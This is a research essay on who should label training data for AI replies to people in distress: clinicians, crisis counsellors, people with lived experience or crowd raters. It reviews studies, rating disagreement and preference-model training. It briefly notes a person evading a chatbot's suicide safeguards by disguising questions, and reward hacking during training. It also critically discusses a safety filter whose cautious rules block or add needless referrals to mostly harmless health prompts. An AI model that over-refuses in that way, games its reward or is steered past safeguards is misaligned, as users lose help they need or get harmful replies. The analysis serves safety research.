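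Many other judgements don't depend on predicting who will attempt suicide. A clinician may be unable to say which of two callers will make an attempt and still know that a helper should ask both directly about suicide. If nobody can reliably predict who will die, a chatbot shouldn't wait until the danger is certain before asking. VERA-MH requires a chatbot to ask clearly about suicide whenever a user shows signs of possible risk, and penalizes it for repeating the question without a new reason.

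None of this research suggests that untrained people predict suicide better than clinicians do. Clinicians' record on prediction weakens the case for treating their ratings as the truth, but not the case for preferring them to crowd raters' ratings. Support for that preference has to come from evidence about how people judge responses, such as the SIRI-2 scores.

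## What do crisis counsellors and people with lived experience add?

Psychiatrist B in the Stanford study worried that a cold response might drive someone away, but B was guessing how a user would react. People who have been suicidal or have lived with an eating disorder can say how such a response would have felt to them, and crisis counsellors have seen many people decide whether to continue a chat. Both groups might therefore be better than clinicians at judging whether a response feels dismissive, whether a helpline number comes across as rejection, and whether the person would keep talking.

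### When a helpline number feels like rejection

Clinicians tend to want an early referral. The therapists who assessed seven chatbots for *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* said the chatbots didn't connect a suicidal user to crisis services, weren't directive enough and didn't assess risk properly. Only three chatbots gave a specific number to call, and two of those gave it two messages after the user disclosed suicidal thoughts.

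Saltz and Leibowicz heard from people with lived experience that some avoid helplines because a call could lead to "active rescue", in which emergency services intervene and may take the caller to hospital against their will. This fear is particularly strong in minority groups who are more at risk of police violence. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that how a referral is made matters as much as the referral itself. They contrast giving someone only a phone number with a "warm handoff", in which one helper puts the person directly in touch with the next.

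Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, collected written accounts from 53 American adults who had used an AI chatbot during a mental health crisis. More than half had never tried a helpline, and only three said they were often or always likely to contact one. One participant was frustrated by repeated referrals to helplines. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) treats a user's refusal of a referral as an expected response that current frameworks for testing chatbots don't cover. A rater who checks only for a helpline number would give full marks to a chatbot that repeats the number after every refusal.

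Some simple algebra shows why it matters whether the person keeps talking. Suppose a reply that gives a number and ends the conversation leads a fraction $r$ of users to call. Another reply asks what is going on and offers the number later. It keeps a fraction $c$ of users talking, and a fraction $h$ of those go on to call. If nobody who leaves early calls, the second reply leads more people to call when

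$$c\,h > r, \quad\text{that is,}\quad c > \frac{r}{h}$$

If $r$ is 5% and $h$ is 15%, both invented values, the second reply is better when more than a third of users stay. Clinicians and counsellors may know more about how to raise $h$, while people who have been in the user's position may be better at estimating $c$. The calculation leaves out people in immediate danger, for whom even a short delay could be the most important factor.

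People who have used helplines don't seem to object to referrals as such. The sixteen Australian men interviewed for *Put your personality into the call*, who had all called a helpline, wanted an authentic connection and room to tell their story, but also help finding other services when they needed it. People complain about human responders as well as machines. In *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, young adults with suicidal thoughts disliked generic replies from human counsellors, which could feel robotic.

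A reply that makes someone feel heard can still be dangerous. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) used a language model to play vulnerable users in conversations with real chatbots. In three of the cases it describes, the harmful replies were warm, and in another the chatbot's emotional closeness deepened the user's dependence and made suicidal thoughts seem normal. A rater asked only "Would you keep talking?" might approve of all four.

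### Advising, writing, testing and rating

When a developer says that it involved people with lived experience, it could mean that they commented on rules or designs, wrote test messages, talked to a chatbot and reported what happened, or labelled particular replies. Only the last group, the raters, produce labels that can be used directly to train a preference model.

Most of the work that developers have made public is advice. People with lived experience gave advice at Partnership on AI's workshop and as members of the suicide-prevention association's panel for Anthropic. Crisis specialists have advised too. Eisenberg, a clinical psychologist, and Pienaar, who has worked mainly with crisis text services, wrote a guide for developers that ThroughLine published. *Suicidal ideation & self harm detection in conversational AI* matches four levels of risk to suitable responses. Advisers can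 raise problems that nobody else had considered, such as the fear of active rescue. But a company can ignore their advice, and outsiders usually can't tell whether it did.

People with lived experience could be especially useful for writing test messages, because they know how people hide what they are going through. Saltz and Leibowicz cite an essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who describes disguising his questions to get past a chatbot's safeguards while he was suicidal. In the VERA-MH study, clinicians judged whether the simulated users were believable. Bentley and colleagues report that the clinicians typically found the users "mostly realistic" overall but their way of communicating only "somewhat realistic". People who had once written messages like these might have been able to say what was unrealistic about them.

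Sharon Maxwell was a tester when she tried Tessa. Ajmani and colleagues' respondents are harder to classify, because they had used chatbots for their own reasons and described the experience afterwards. They were closest to advisers, although each also gave a satisfaction score for one remembered conversation. *Collective Voice* (2025) describes a chatbot that passes on support from people who have recovered from an eating disorder. Their role is closer to writing ideal responses than to rating.

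### People who had been suicidal rated replies to their own cases

In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) asked the same people to supply test cases and rate the replies. They recruited 52 people through Prolific who had been suicidal or had harmed themselves. The researchers turned each person's survey answers into an anonymous case description, then had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet suggest immediate actions, write a supportive message and propose follow-up questions. Later, 36 of the participants each rated one model's answers to their own case.

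Thirty-one of the 36 agreed with the suggested actions, but only 23 thought the supportive message would have made them feel understood. At least eight people, then, agreed with the advice but did not think they would have felt understood. Some participants in the wider study, which also covered partner violence and substance misuse, called the answers generic or "robotic". A clinician who checked only the recommended actions would have missed these reactions.

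The participants gave their highest score, 4.28 out of 5, to the relevance of the questions about immediate risk. This suggests that they saw the point of direct questions, though someone can find a question relevant and still not want to answer it.

The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the share who would have felt understood runs from about 48% to 78%. Participants rated the accuracy of the case descriptions at only 3.14 out of 5, so some may have felt misunderstood by the researchers rather than by the model. The descriptions were written in the third person and presented each participant as a patient at a clinic, so the models were not answering a message from someone in distress. Newer models have since replaced both.

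Vowels and colleagues also used the participants' own ratings as the reference label for severity. Each participant rated the highest level of risk they thought they had faced, and GPT-4 gave the same rating in 80% of the suicide and self-harm cases. The researchers justify this choice by citing clinicians' modest record of predicting suicide, but accept that a self-rating isn't a diagnosis. Participants were also judging their risk in hindsight, knowing that they had survived.

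### Women with eating disorders who missed harmful replies

For *Private Yet Social* (2024), Choi, Kim and colleagues recruited 26 women with eating disorders as testers. Half had a formal diagnosis and half self-identified. Their average score on a standard questionnaire was 4.33, slightly above the 4.02 typical of people with a diagnosis, so most were probably still ill. They talked to WellnessBot, a chatbot the researchers had built on GPT-4, in Korean for ten days.

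Twenty of the 25 women who answered found WellnessBot helpful or very helpful for their recovery, and 22 wanted to keep using such a chatbot. Several valued being able to talk without being judged. One said her friends didn't know the difference between overeating and a symptom of her illness, so when she told them she had binged, they replied that they sometimes did too. She thought WellnessBot understood the difference. A crowd rater could easily make the same mistake as her friends, so experience like hers would be useful in a rater.

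The researchers found harmful replies in WellnessBot's chat logs, but none of the women reported any harm from it in the interviews afterwards. The researchers had warned them all that the chatbot might give harmful advice. It congratulated one woman on losing weight and told a woman with anorexia that she had done well to resist eating more. It also agreed with another woman that her family conflicts could wait, although she had named them as the root of her illness.

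Choi and colleagues blame misplaced trust. Many of the women thought an AI system must be reliable because it had learned from data, and one assumed the data included accounts from people who had recovered. The illness may also have contributed. Someone with anorexia may want to be praised for eating less, which fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people are most biased when they rate replies to their own messages.

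The study still doesn't show that these women would be bad raters. Nobody asked them to review each reply and mark the harmful ones, and someone who lets a remark pass in conversation may object to it when asked. The researchers decided which replies were harmful, and they were specialists in human-computer interaction, not clinicians. They give examples but no count, so it's unclear how many harmful replies the logs contain.

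Maxwell, by contrast, recognised the harm in Tessa's advice straight away. She was testing Tessa, whereas the women in Choi and colleagues' study wanted support. Maxwell may have noticed more because she was further into recovery, knew more, or was looking for problems. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people who are ill and people who have recovered to mark anything harmful in the same replies.

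Users do notice some harms. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a review, cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. The figure depends on how the adolescents remembered and interpreted their conversations, but open encouragement to self-harm is much easier to recognise than a subtler harm such as praise for skipping a snack.

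### Nobody seems to have compared them with clinicians directly

No published study appears to have asked clinicians and people with lived experience to rate the same AI replies. The closest evidence concerns replies written by people, and it seems mixed. In Kumar and colleagues' study, the experts' ratings poorly predicted how a reply had felt to the person who received it. But on the Suicide Intervention Response Inventory, counsellors with a history of suicidality gave ratings that were further from the suicidologists' than other counsellors' ratings were.

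Both results could be true, because the people in Kumar and colleagues' study said how a reply felt, while the counsellors judged whether it was appropriate. Personal experience might help someone judge how a reply feels but make it harder to judge whether it is appropriate. The counsellors might also have seen something that the suicidologists missed, but their scores can't show whether they did.

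Long experience of therapy doesn't seem to make people rate AI answers more harshly. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), participants rated answers from language models above answers from therapists, and those with more than ten years' experience of therapy rated Llama more favourably. The professionals in Li and colleagues' study also preferred Llama's answers to therapists' forum posts. Professionals and experienced clients may therefore not disagree much on ordinary questions about mental health. Harder cases, such as a user who has just refused a referral, would be a better test of what lived experience adds.

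### Crisis counsellors and their protocol

Crisis counsellors have a clearer standard than most raters. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a common method called QPR ("question, persuade, refer"), which people without clinical training can learn. The helper asks whether the person is thinking of hurting themselves and whether they have a plan, persuades them to accept help, and refers them to someone who can give it.

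The protocol could change how a rater judges the replies to the bereaved man. When he says his family would be "better off if I stayed away", a trained counsellor should recognise a possible sign of suicidal thoughts, because feeling like a burden is a known warning sign. The reply that agrees with him fails because it asks nothing. A counsellor who applies the protocol strictly might also mark down the better reply, which asks what he has in mind but doesn't mention suicide. A clinician might accept that open question as a first step and expect a direct question about suicide to follow.

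*Exploring Applications of AI in the Crisis Line Sector* lists empathy, active listening, joint problem-solving and safety planning among crisis counsellors' tasks. A safety plan is a written list of someone's warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact, so a helpline number on its own doesn't count as one. Counsellors who draw up these plans with callers could tell whether a chatbot had made a real plan or something that only looked like one.

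There is some evidence that counsellors can judge replies well. In Belgium, experienced crisis-line volunteers scored slightly better on SIRI-2 than general practitioners. But the replies in SIRI-2 come from human helpers, and no published study appears to report crisis counsellors' ratings of chatbot replies separately from those of other experts. Specialists from Crisis Text Line advised Transluce, but automated judges did the scoring.

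Counsellors also have a limited view. They meet only the people who get in touch, so they may underestimate how many users would ignore a helpline number. Most of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents had never tried a helpline, and a third had turned to AI because they feared that other people would judge them. Clinicians have the same problem, since by some counts more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment.

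Chatbots are also in a different position from counsellors, who can call the emergency services if they think someone is about to die. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no developer that alerted the police or connected users directly to a person in cases of suicide or self-harm. One person they consulted suggested treating chatbots as "gatekeepers", a term for people trained to ask questions and direct someone to care. QPR would suit that role, but a developer would still have to decide what the chatbot should do when the user says no.

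Ajmani and colleagues interviewed six clinicians and ten advocates, who considered human contact essential in a crisis. The researchers concluded that a responsible reply leaves the user more prepared to take a positive step, such as talking to a friend, and less likely to act on a harmful intention. Their proposed standard also covers refusals. A rater using it could credit a reply that persuades someone to text a sister tomorrow, even if they won't call a helpline tonight. The standard is harder to apply than checking for a phone number, because the rater has to guess how prepared the user has become.

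### Grief has no agreed best reply

With suicide, raters can at least check whether a chatbot noticed the danger and responded to it. Responses to grief are harder to judge because most bereaved people are not ill, and there is often no point at which a particular response becomes necessary. Diagnostic manuals also differ on when prolonged grief disorder can be diagnosed. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 allows a diagnosis six months after a death, while the American Psychiatric Association's DSM-5-TR requires 12 months for adults, so someone widowed nine months ago could have the disorder under ICD-11 but not under DSM-5-TR. Neither manual specifies how a chatbot should respond to someone in the first weeks after a death.

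Clinicians using either manual are also expected to consider what is normal in the person's culture. Suppose a widow tells a chatbot that she sets a place for her husband at dinner and talks to him about her day. A rater whose family mourns briefly and in private might want the chatbot to suggest counselling. Another rater, whose family talks to dead relatives at every festival, might find that suggestion insulting. If a developer averages ratings like these, the result depends on how many raters it hired from each background.

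The right response also depends on the kind of loss. *Non-death loss and GenAI* considers grief for people who are still alive, and AI systems that imitate them. Encouraging someone to accept a loss may be kind after a death but harmful after an estrangement they could still repair. The bereaved man's mother has died and his brother has stopped talking to him. The agreeing reply treats the estrangement as if it were as final as the death.

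Chatbots' replies about grief show how hard it is to pick a reference label. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that language models recommend, includes a case of "uncomplicated bereavement", or grief that follows a normal course. In a reply about psychotherapy for the patient, Grok 4.5 explained that grief has no fixed timeline and suggested grief counselling. Grok 4.6 suggested parts of a therapy designed for complicated grief, especially if the waves of grief felt overwhelming. Bereavement counsellors might disagree about whether this is sensible help or unnecessary treatment for ordinary sadness.

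No published study appears to have had bereaved people or bereavement counsellors rate replies from a general chatbot. One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents turned to ChatGPT after losing their father, but a single account can't show what bereaved people generally want.

The nearest ratings come from people whose relationships had ended. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), 94 people rated a session with a chatbot designed to help them question their beliefs about the breakup, and 109 rated a survey-only app. The chatbot group rated their likelihood of recommending it at 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.8 for the app group. They also gave much higher ratings for empathy and support. So people who have suffered a loss don't always resent a chatbot that questions their account. However, nobody in the study used a chatbot that simply agreed with them, so the ratings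 can't show whether people prefer to be questioned or agreed with. People grieving a death may also want to hear different things from people going through a breakup.

Most other research on AI and grief concerns griefbots, chatbots that imitate someone who has died. Members of the public interviewed for *Exploring public perceptions of artificial intelligence in bereavement support* thought griefbots might bring comfort and a chance to deal with regrets, but worried about dependence, disrupted grieving and stigma. *Mental Health Professionals' Views on Artificial Intelligence as an Aide for Children*, which covers children who lose a parent to cancer, notes that researchers had not yet tested the psychological effects of griefbots. These opinions are about a specialised product and don't show how an ordinary assistant should answer a grieving user.

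For grief, a developer might therefore learn more by asking raters to identify clear faults than to choose the better of two decent replies. Raters from different backgrounds could probably agree that a chatbot shouldn't tell someone they should be over their loss by now, invent a relative's motives or miss a hint of suicide. Where raters disagree on other points, the developer could accept several kinds of reply.

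### Who takes part, and how researchers protect them

An objection to using raters with lived experience is that one person's history doesn't represent everyone's. Vowels and colleagues partly avoided this problem by asking people only about their own cases, on which they are the best authority. But each case had a different rater, so the study can't show whether two people with similar histories would agree about the same reply.

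Hiring several raters per reply would help, but a small group can still miss a common reaction. If a reply would make 20% of suicidal people feel dismissed, the probability that none of five randomly chosen raters objects is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. A developer would need 14 raters to have a 95% chance of getting at least one objection. The developer would also have to avoid discarding that objection in a majority vote.

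The people who take part may also differ from those who most need help. Vowels and colleagues excluded anyone currently at risk, so their raters were recalling a past crisis. Ajmani and colleagues recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, an advocacy organisation, and accepted only people who had used AI in a crisis. In that group, 79% were satisfied with the conversation they described. People who gave up on chatbots after a bad experience may have been less likely to respond, and the survey could not include people who had died. The researchers also surveyed nobody under 18 and relied on people who run youth organisations to speak for teenagers.

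Choi and colleagues recruited women who were still unwell, including some who had never had treatment, and those women didn't report the harmful replies. People in recovery may find it easier to recognise what contributed to their illness, while people who are still unwell know how a reply feels while they are ill, so neither group is enough on its own. A developer could recruit both, record how long ago each rater was last unwell, and check whether this affects their ratings.

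Taking part can also cause distress, and the studies protected people in different ways. Vowels and colleagues screened out people at current risk and gave participants a list of crisis services. Ajmani and colleagues designed their survey with clinicians and asked for written accounts, which are less likely than spoken ones to make people relive a trauma. Respondents could stay anonymous, stop easily and find links to support throughout the survey. The researchers interviewed only clinicians and advocates.

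Choi and colleagues took more risk, because they couldn't know in advance what WellnessBot would write. They checked each woman's recovery goals before the study and asked for changes to unsafe ones, such as a goal to lose weight. Two of the researchers then read the conversations every day, ready to step in if the chatbot encouraged self-harm or put someone's life in danger, which it never did. They left less serious errors uncorrected until the final interviews to see whether the women would notice them. A woman with anorexia could have believed for days that she had done well to eat less. If participants rated existing replies instead of testing a live chatbot, researchers could read every reply first and explain what was wrong with the harmful ones as soon as the session ended.

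These safeguards were for a survey of about 45 minutes or a ten-day trial, but a paid rater might read about suicide or eating disorders for months. A developer would also need to limit raters' hours, let them choose their subjects, and pay them in full if they stop early, so that nobody keeps reading because they need the money. Excluding everyone currently at risk would be safer still, but then raters could only describe from memory how a reply feels during a crisis.

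## Does training on expert ratings close the gap?

Training on expert ratings makes an assistant better at answering people in distress only if four conditions hold. The experts' labels must be closer to the right answer than the crowd's. Enough of those labels must cover messages where a bad reply could do serious harm. The model must be able to distinguish the messages that call for the experts' rule. What it learns must also carry over to new messages and long conversations. Failing one condition can undo success on the others. For example, perfect labels won't help a suicidal user if the model treats their message as small talk.

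### Are the experts' labels any better?

Untrained people did badly on SIRI-2, and lay raters missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters marked. Experts therefore probably catch faults that a crowd overlooks. But two groups' labels can differ by chance, which is hard to rule out when only a few people rate each reply.

In the MultiPref data set, two experts and two crowd raters labelled each of 10,461 comparisons between replies to general questions. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as people with graduate degrees in the relevant subject. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd raters also agreed with each other. The experts and the crowd raters preferred opposite replies in 9.2% of these comparisons.

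That looks like evidence of two different rules, but two groups with identical opinions could produce it. Suppose that on every item 80% of experts and 80% of crowd raters would prefer the same reply. Among items where both pairs agree internally, the pairs would still choose opposite replies this often:

$$\frac{2 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2^2}{(0.8^2 + 0.2^2)^2} = \frac{0.0512}{0.4624} \approx 11\%$$

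MultiPref has two raters in each group, enough to subtract the disagreement within groups, but Jha doesn't report that figure. The two experts who labelled each item disagreed 50.1% of the time.

Jha also found that three language models agreed with the crowd's majority 4 to 7 percentage points more often than with the experts'. The models may have learned from crowd ratings, though Jha couldn't test this. If the same holds for mental health, a developer who uses a model instead of clinicians to save money may get ratings closer to the crowd's than to clinicians'.

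Clinicians' labels are more consistent when the replies differ a lot in quality. Li and colleagues report alphas of 0.72 to 0.83 among their 100 professionals, who compared weak forum answers with much better ones from Llama 3.3. The Stanford psychiatrists agreed poorly, but the replies they rated seem to have been closer in quality. Expert labels are therefore most likely to be an improvement where a reply has a clear fault, such as ignoring a hint of suicide. The case for them is weaker when both replies are decent and the choice depends on a clinician's priorities.

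### How many expert comparisons does it take?

Suppose a developer has 1,000 crowd comparisons between a worse and a better reply to messages like the bereaved man's, and 65% of them favour the worse reply. Experts favour the better reply 80% of the time. If the developer adds $n$ expert comparisons to the pool, the share that favours the worse reply is

$$\frac{650 + 0.2n}{1000 + n}$$

With 250 expert comparisons, 56% of the pool still favours the worse reply. The developer needs more than 500 expert comparisons to reverse the majority. The table uses the Bradley-Terry formula to show what a preference model would learn from several versions of the data.

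| Training data | Share favouring the worse reply | Reply with the higher score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 crowd comparisons | 65% | Worse, by 0.62 points |
| The same, plus 250 expert comparisons | 56% | Worse, by 0.24 points |
| The same, plus 500 expert comparisons | 50% | Neither |
| 1,000 crowd comparisons, plus 250 expert comparisons with four times the weight | 42.5% | Better, by 0.30 points |
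| 250 expert comparisons alone | 20% | Better, by 1.39 points |

The developer already knows the experts' opinion fairly precisely from 250 comparisons. If the comparisons are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the experts' 80% runs from about 75% to 85%. But the crowd outvotes the experts. The developer could reverse the majority without hiring anyone else by giving each expert comparison a weight above two, though this would also magnify mistakes. If one clinician who misread the instructions supplied 50 of the comparisons, a weight of four would make those 50 count as much as 200 crowd ratings.

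If the experts split evenly, adding more of their comparisons or giving them more weight weakens the crowd's preference for the worse reply but never reverses it. With 10,000 expert comparisons that favour each reply equally often, 51.4% of the pool would still favour the worse one.

A developer can avoid pooling expert and crowd comparisons by training a separate preference model for high-stakes messages on expert comparisons alone. The assistant then has to recognise those messages. Suppose it produces each reply as often as the relevant raters prefer it. If it sends 90% of high-stakes messages to the expert model and the rest to the crowd model, the worse reply appears 24.5% of the time. If it recognises only half of them, the figure rises to 42.5%, the same as when expert comparisons are pooled with the crowd's and given four times the weight.

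Real messages also vary far more than this example does, so a developer needs expert labels on many kinds of crisis. *MentalHospital* (2026) describes one way to use clinicians' time more efficiently. Its automated evaluator of psychiatric consultations produces several candidate assessments, and clinicians choose between them only when the evaluator has low confidence. Those choices then become training data. However, clinicians never see the cases in which the evaluator is confident and wrong. A model that has learned to rate warm agreement highly may well be confident about the reply to the bereaved man.

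### What happened when researchers trained models

Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, built a training set called PsyCoPref. Experts in social work and psychiatry helped write seven principles for a good reply, such as showing empathy, avoiding harm and encouraging people to explore their own feelings. The researchers collected 26,483 messages from people seeking help and drew replies from a pool of 20 language models. GPT-4o, rather than the experts, then scored the replies against the principles, which produced about 36,000 comparisons. Two psychotherapists checked 200 of these. One agreed with GPT-4o on 184 and the other on 170, and they agreed with each other on 174.

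A small preference model trained only on general comparisons picked the same reply as GPT-4o in 82% of test pairs. Adding PsyCoPref to the training data raised this to 98%. Accuracy on a general test of preference models also rose slightly, from 83.6% to 86.1%, so the counselling data evidently didn't make the model worse on other subjects.

However, the 98% measures how well the model predicts GPT-4o's labels, which the therapists matched only 88.5% of the time on average. The test pairs were also easy, because each contrasted the best and worst of four replies. A much larger preference model scored 87.3% on the same test without training on PsyCoPref, so models can learn some of the same preferences from general data.

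Zhang and colleagues used their preference model to train an assistant, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. GPT-4o compared its replies with GPT-4o's own and preferred Llama's in 29% of cases before training and 87% afterwards. When the researchers told the models to write replies of similar length, the figures were 18.5% and 77%, so longer replies explain some of the advantage, but not most of it. GPT-4o also supplied the labels, so using it to judge the result is circular. The two therapists provided better evidence. They compared 200 pairs without knowing which model had written which reply, and they also clearly preferred the trained model, making the same choice as GPT-4o in 82.5% of cases.

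Only 529 of the messages, or 2%, are in the crisis and safety category. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's replies for 90.8% of the test messages in this category, compared with 33.8% before training. The published percentages are consistent with a test of only 65 such messages, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 81% to 96% for the higher figure. Even 81% would be a large improvement, but nobody reports how many of these replies a clinician would have called safe.

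An example from Zhang and colleagues also raises doubts about what the model learned. Someone writes that they are increasingly paranoid and fear that relatives will kill them. The researchers praise the trained model's reply for acknowledging the person's distress in detail and inviting them to look for patterns and triggers. Neither that reply nor GPT-4o's suggests a psychiatric assessment. Leaving this out may be reasonable for a model instructed to act as the therapist, but the same reply from a general assistant could delay treatment for psychosis.

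Training for too long on a fixed set of comparisons eventually made the assistant worse. Zhang and colleagues link this to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without giving better answers. Training was more stable when the comparisons came from the assistant's own latest replies. But it would be hard to have human experts label those replies, because each round involved eight replies to each of 6,400 messages. At about $4 per rating, which is what Weilnhammer and colleagues paid doctors, one round would cost more than $200,000. In practice a preference model has to rate the replies instead, and its mistakes can accumulate.

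Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, started with a survey of 335 people who had had a mental health disorder in the past two years. Of these, 62.7% gave empathy their highest rating among five qualities. The researchers turned 150 of the surveys into profiles and had GPT-5 role-play those people while ranking replies to messages from Reddit. The training labels are therefore GPT-5's predictions of what the participants would have chosen.

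A model trained only on the empathy rankings beat the other models on empathy in 93.6% of comparisons, but on safety in only 47.8%. When the researchers trained for safety as well, the win rate for empathy fell to 77.6% and the win rate for safety rose to 62.6%. A developer who trains only on what users say they value most may give up some safety. But the simulated patients also judged which replies were safer, so these percentages don't measure safety as a clinician would see it. The final model had to balance safety with five other qualities, and its safety advantage over the untrained model was no longer statistically significant.

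Six licensed clinicians then compared the final model with the untrained one on 100 questions, without knowing which was which. They preferred the trained model overall but often disagreed with one another. Kappa was 0.184 for safety and 0.048 for overall preference. Kappa tends to be low when most votes go the same way, so the disagreement on overall preference is smaller than 0.048 suggests. Still, a clinician's overall preference matched the majority of the others only 65.5% of the time.

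Beikzadeh and colleagues also report that GPT-5's choice matched the clinicians' majority on 70.3% of the questions where the clinicians had one. GPT-5 picked the trained model on every one of those questions, so 70.3% is also the share on which most clinicians preferred the trained model. The published counts imply that this was 64 of about 91 questions. Clinicians preferred the untrained model on 27. A developer who relied on GPT-5's choices would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

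Crowd raters on Prolific also compared these two models and preferred the trained one. But Beikzadeh and colleagues don't say whether these raters saw the same questions as the clinicians, and they don't compare the two groups' choices item by item.

Both studies show that training a small model towards a therapeutic standard can change it in ways that clinicians like. Neither study trained one model on experts' labels and another on crowd raters' labels of the same replies, so neither can show what experts add. Crowd raters' labels might have improved such weak models about as much. OpenAI's before-and-after figures can't isolate the clinicians' contribution either.

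### Recognising when the experts' rule applies

A clear rule is of little use if the model can't tell when to apply it. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, measured this difficulty with a filter that checks a chatbot's replies, instead of a trained model. Two people whom they call clinicians, both doctoral trainees in clinical psychology, corrected and finalised four rules:

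- If the user is in crisis or the conversation concerns self-harm, the reply must contain one of two American emergency numbers.
- If the user's distress or difficulty in functioning is at least moderate, the reply must suggest seeing a professional.
- The reply must never give a dose, or instructions for taking a medicine that it names.
- When the subject is self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not affirm the behaviour or include a numerical target.

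A language model answers 15 questions about the message and reply, such as how distressed the user seems, and a text search checks for the emergency numbers. A program then applies the rules and either lets the reply through, adds a line suggesting professional help, or replaces the reply with a standard message. Each verdict comes with the rule and the facts that produced it, unlike a preference model's score.

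The two trainees rated the same 94 messages. Kappa was 0.79 for the type of crisis, 0.72 for whether the rule on affirming harmful behaviour was relevant, 0.59 for the rule on emergency numbers and 0.50 for the one on referrals. It was 0.88 for medicines, but only five messages involved them. The trainees disagreed on at least one rating for 52 messages, and the more experienced trainee's label became the reference. The rules and reference labels therefore largely reflect one person's judgement.

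Lyu and colleagues ran the filter on 294 conversations and compared it with a language model that judged compliance using the same rules. For the rule on emergency numbers, the reference labels marked 81 replies as compliant and 13 as violations. The filter wrongly flagged 39 of the 81 compliant replies, and the language model wrongly flagged 23. Each missed 2 of the 13 violations. The filter's logic didn't make it more accurate than the language model, because its accuracy was limited by the accuracy of the facts it received.

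Of 65 replies that already contained an emergency number, the language model flagged 55 as lacking one. When the researchers asked the same model only whether each of those 55 replies contained a recognised number, it identified one in 54. The model could therefore detect a number but still misapply the rule requiring one. This supports asking an automated judge narrow questions, as VERA-MH does, and leaving the verdict to a program.

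Lyu and colleagues then tested the effect of revising the rules. Among other changes, the trainees had decided that any conversation about self-injury should require an emergency number, and that only despair about one's life or self, not about a particular situation, should count as acute distress. The researchers ran the old and new versions on 500 new health prompts from a test of needless refusals. The prompts sound risky, but most of the safety models that had screened them judged them harmless. The filter blocked 6% of replies under the old rules and 16% under the new ones.

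Most of the increase came from rewording the questions to match the new definitions, not from the trainees' decisions. When the researchers applied the new rules to the facts the language model had extracted before the revision, only one of the 500 verdicts changed. In 56 cases the model could not determine whether the user was in acute distress, and the filter blocked all 56 because it treats uncertainty as danger. An expert's improvement to a definition can therefore make the system worse if the new definition is harder for the model to apply.

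### What needless referrals cost

The filter also added a line suggesting professional help to 364 of the 500 replies, nearly all because the language model couldn't determine how distressed or impaired the user was. Only 56 reached the user unchanged. If the filter had treated uncertainty as a sign that nothing was wrong, it would have passed 471 replies and blocked 24. Sending every uncertain case to a person would have meant reviewing 431 of the 500.

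When Lyu and colleagues showed the trainees these drawbacks, both kept the cautious setting. That choice is easier to defend on a crisis service than in a general assistant. Lyu and colleagues concede that the filter isn't ready for use and that they have no evidence that the cautious setting catches crises the alternatives would miss.

Needless referrals also harm people. Jafari and colleagues warn that people with little access to professional care may suffer most when a chatbot ends a supportive conversation and sends them elsewhere. People in acute danger suffer when it fails to direct them to help. The frustration that Ajmani and colleagues' respondent felt at repeated referrals suggests that people may also start to ignore them.

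Some of the filter's errors come from rules that are too literal. A reply that quotes a diet target to warn against it breaks the rule on numerical targets. A reply that gives someone in London the right British helpline fails because it lacks an American number. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and a developer could fix them by changing the rules. Training on experts' comparisons might avoid these errors, because an expert can prefer the reply that warns against the target, but then nobody can look up which rule the model has learned.

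### Training when experts disagree

When raters disagree, how a developer should use their labels depends on why their opinions count. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three possibilities: raters may extend the designer's own judgement to more cases, provide evidence about a question that has a right answer, or have the authority to decide. A clinician who notices a missed sign of suicidal intent is providing evidence, so it makes sense to trust careful clinicians more than careless ones. Someone with lived experience who finds a reply dismissive is closer to an authority on how it feels, so being in a minority is not a good reason to discount their rating.

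Developers who treat ratings as evidence can estimate how reliable each rater is. *RE-PO* (2025) did this for MultiPref's 227 raters during training and gave less weight to those whose labels seemed unreliable. It estimated that most raters were reliable, and the resulting models scored higher on a general test of instruction-following than models trained the standard way. In mental health, though, such a method may treat rare knowledge as error. If one eating-disorder specialist keeps objecting to replies that 20 general therapists like, the specialist's labels will fit the overall pattern badly and may be given less weight.

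*PrefMoE* (2026) instead divides the model into several sub-models and a component that learns which of them should handle each comparison, so raters with conflicting standards don't have to share one. Its performance stayed steady as the number of raters grew and the number of comparisons stayed the same, while rival methods got worse. However, the tests used simulated control tasks rather than conversations, and a few hundred expert comparisons would give each sub-model little to learn from.

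Jafari and colleagues recommend jury learning, among other methods. A model learns to predict how each rater would label a reply, and the developer chooses whose predictions count. A jury for messages about food might have three eating-disorder specialists and two people who have recovered from anorexia. This makes the choice of experts explicit, and the developer can change the jury without collecting new labels. But the model needs many ratings from each person to predict that person's labels well. In Li and colleagues' study, each professional rated only 20 replies, which is probably too few.

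A simpler option is to train on the split between raters instead of the majority verdict. Raters often disagree even on ordinary subjects. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found splits in 24% of the examples in HelpSteer2, a general data set with three to five raters per item. Training a model to predict that half of clinicians prefer each reply at least avoids making it falsely confident. But the model still can't distinguish a choice that every clinician found difficult from one where two camps each thought a different reply was obviously better.

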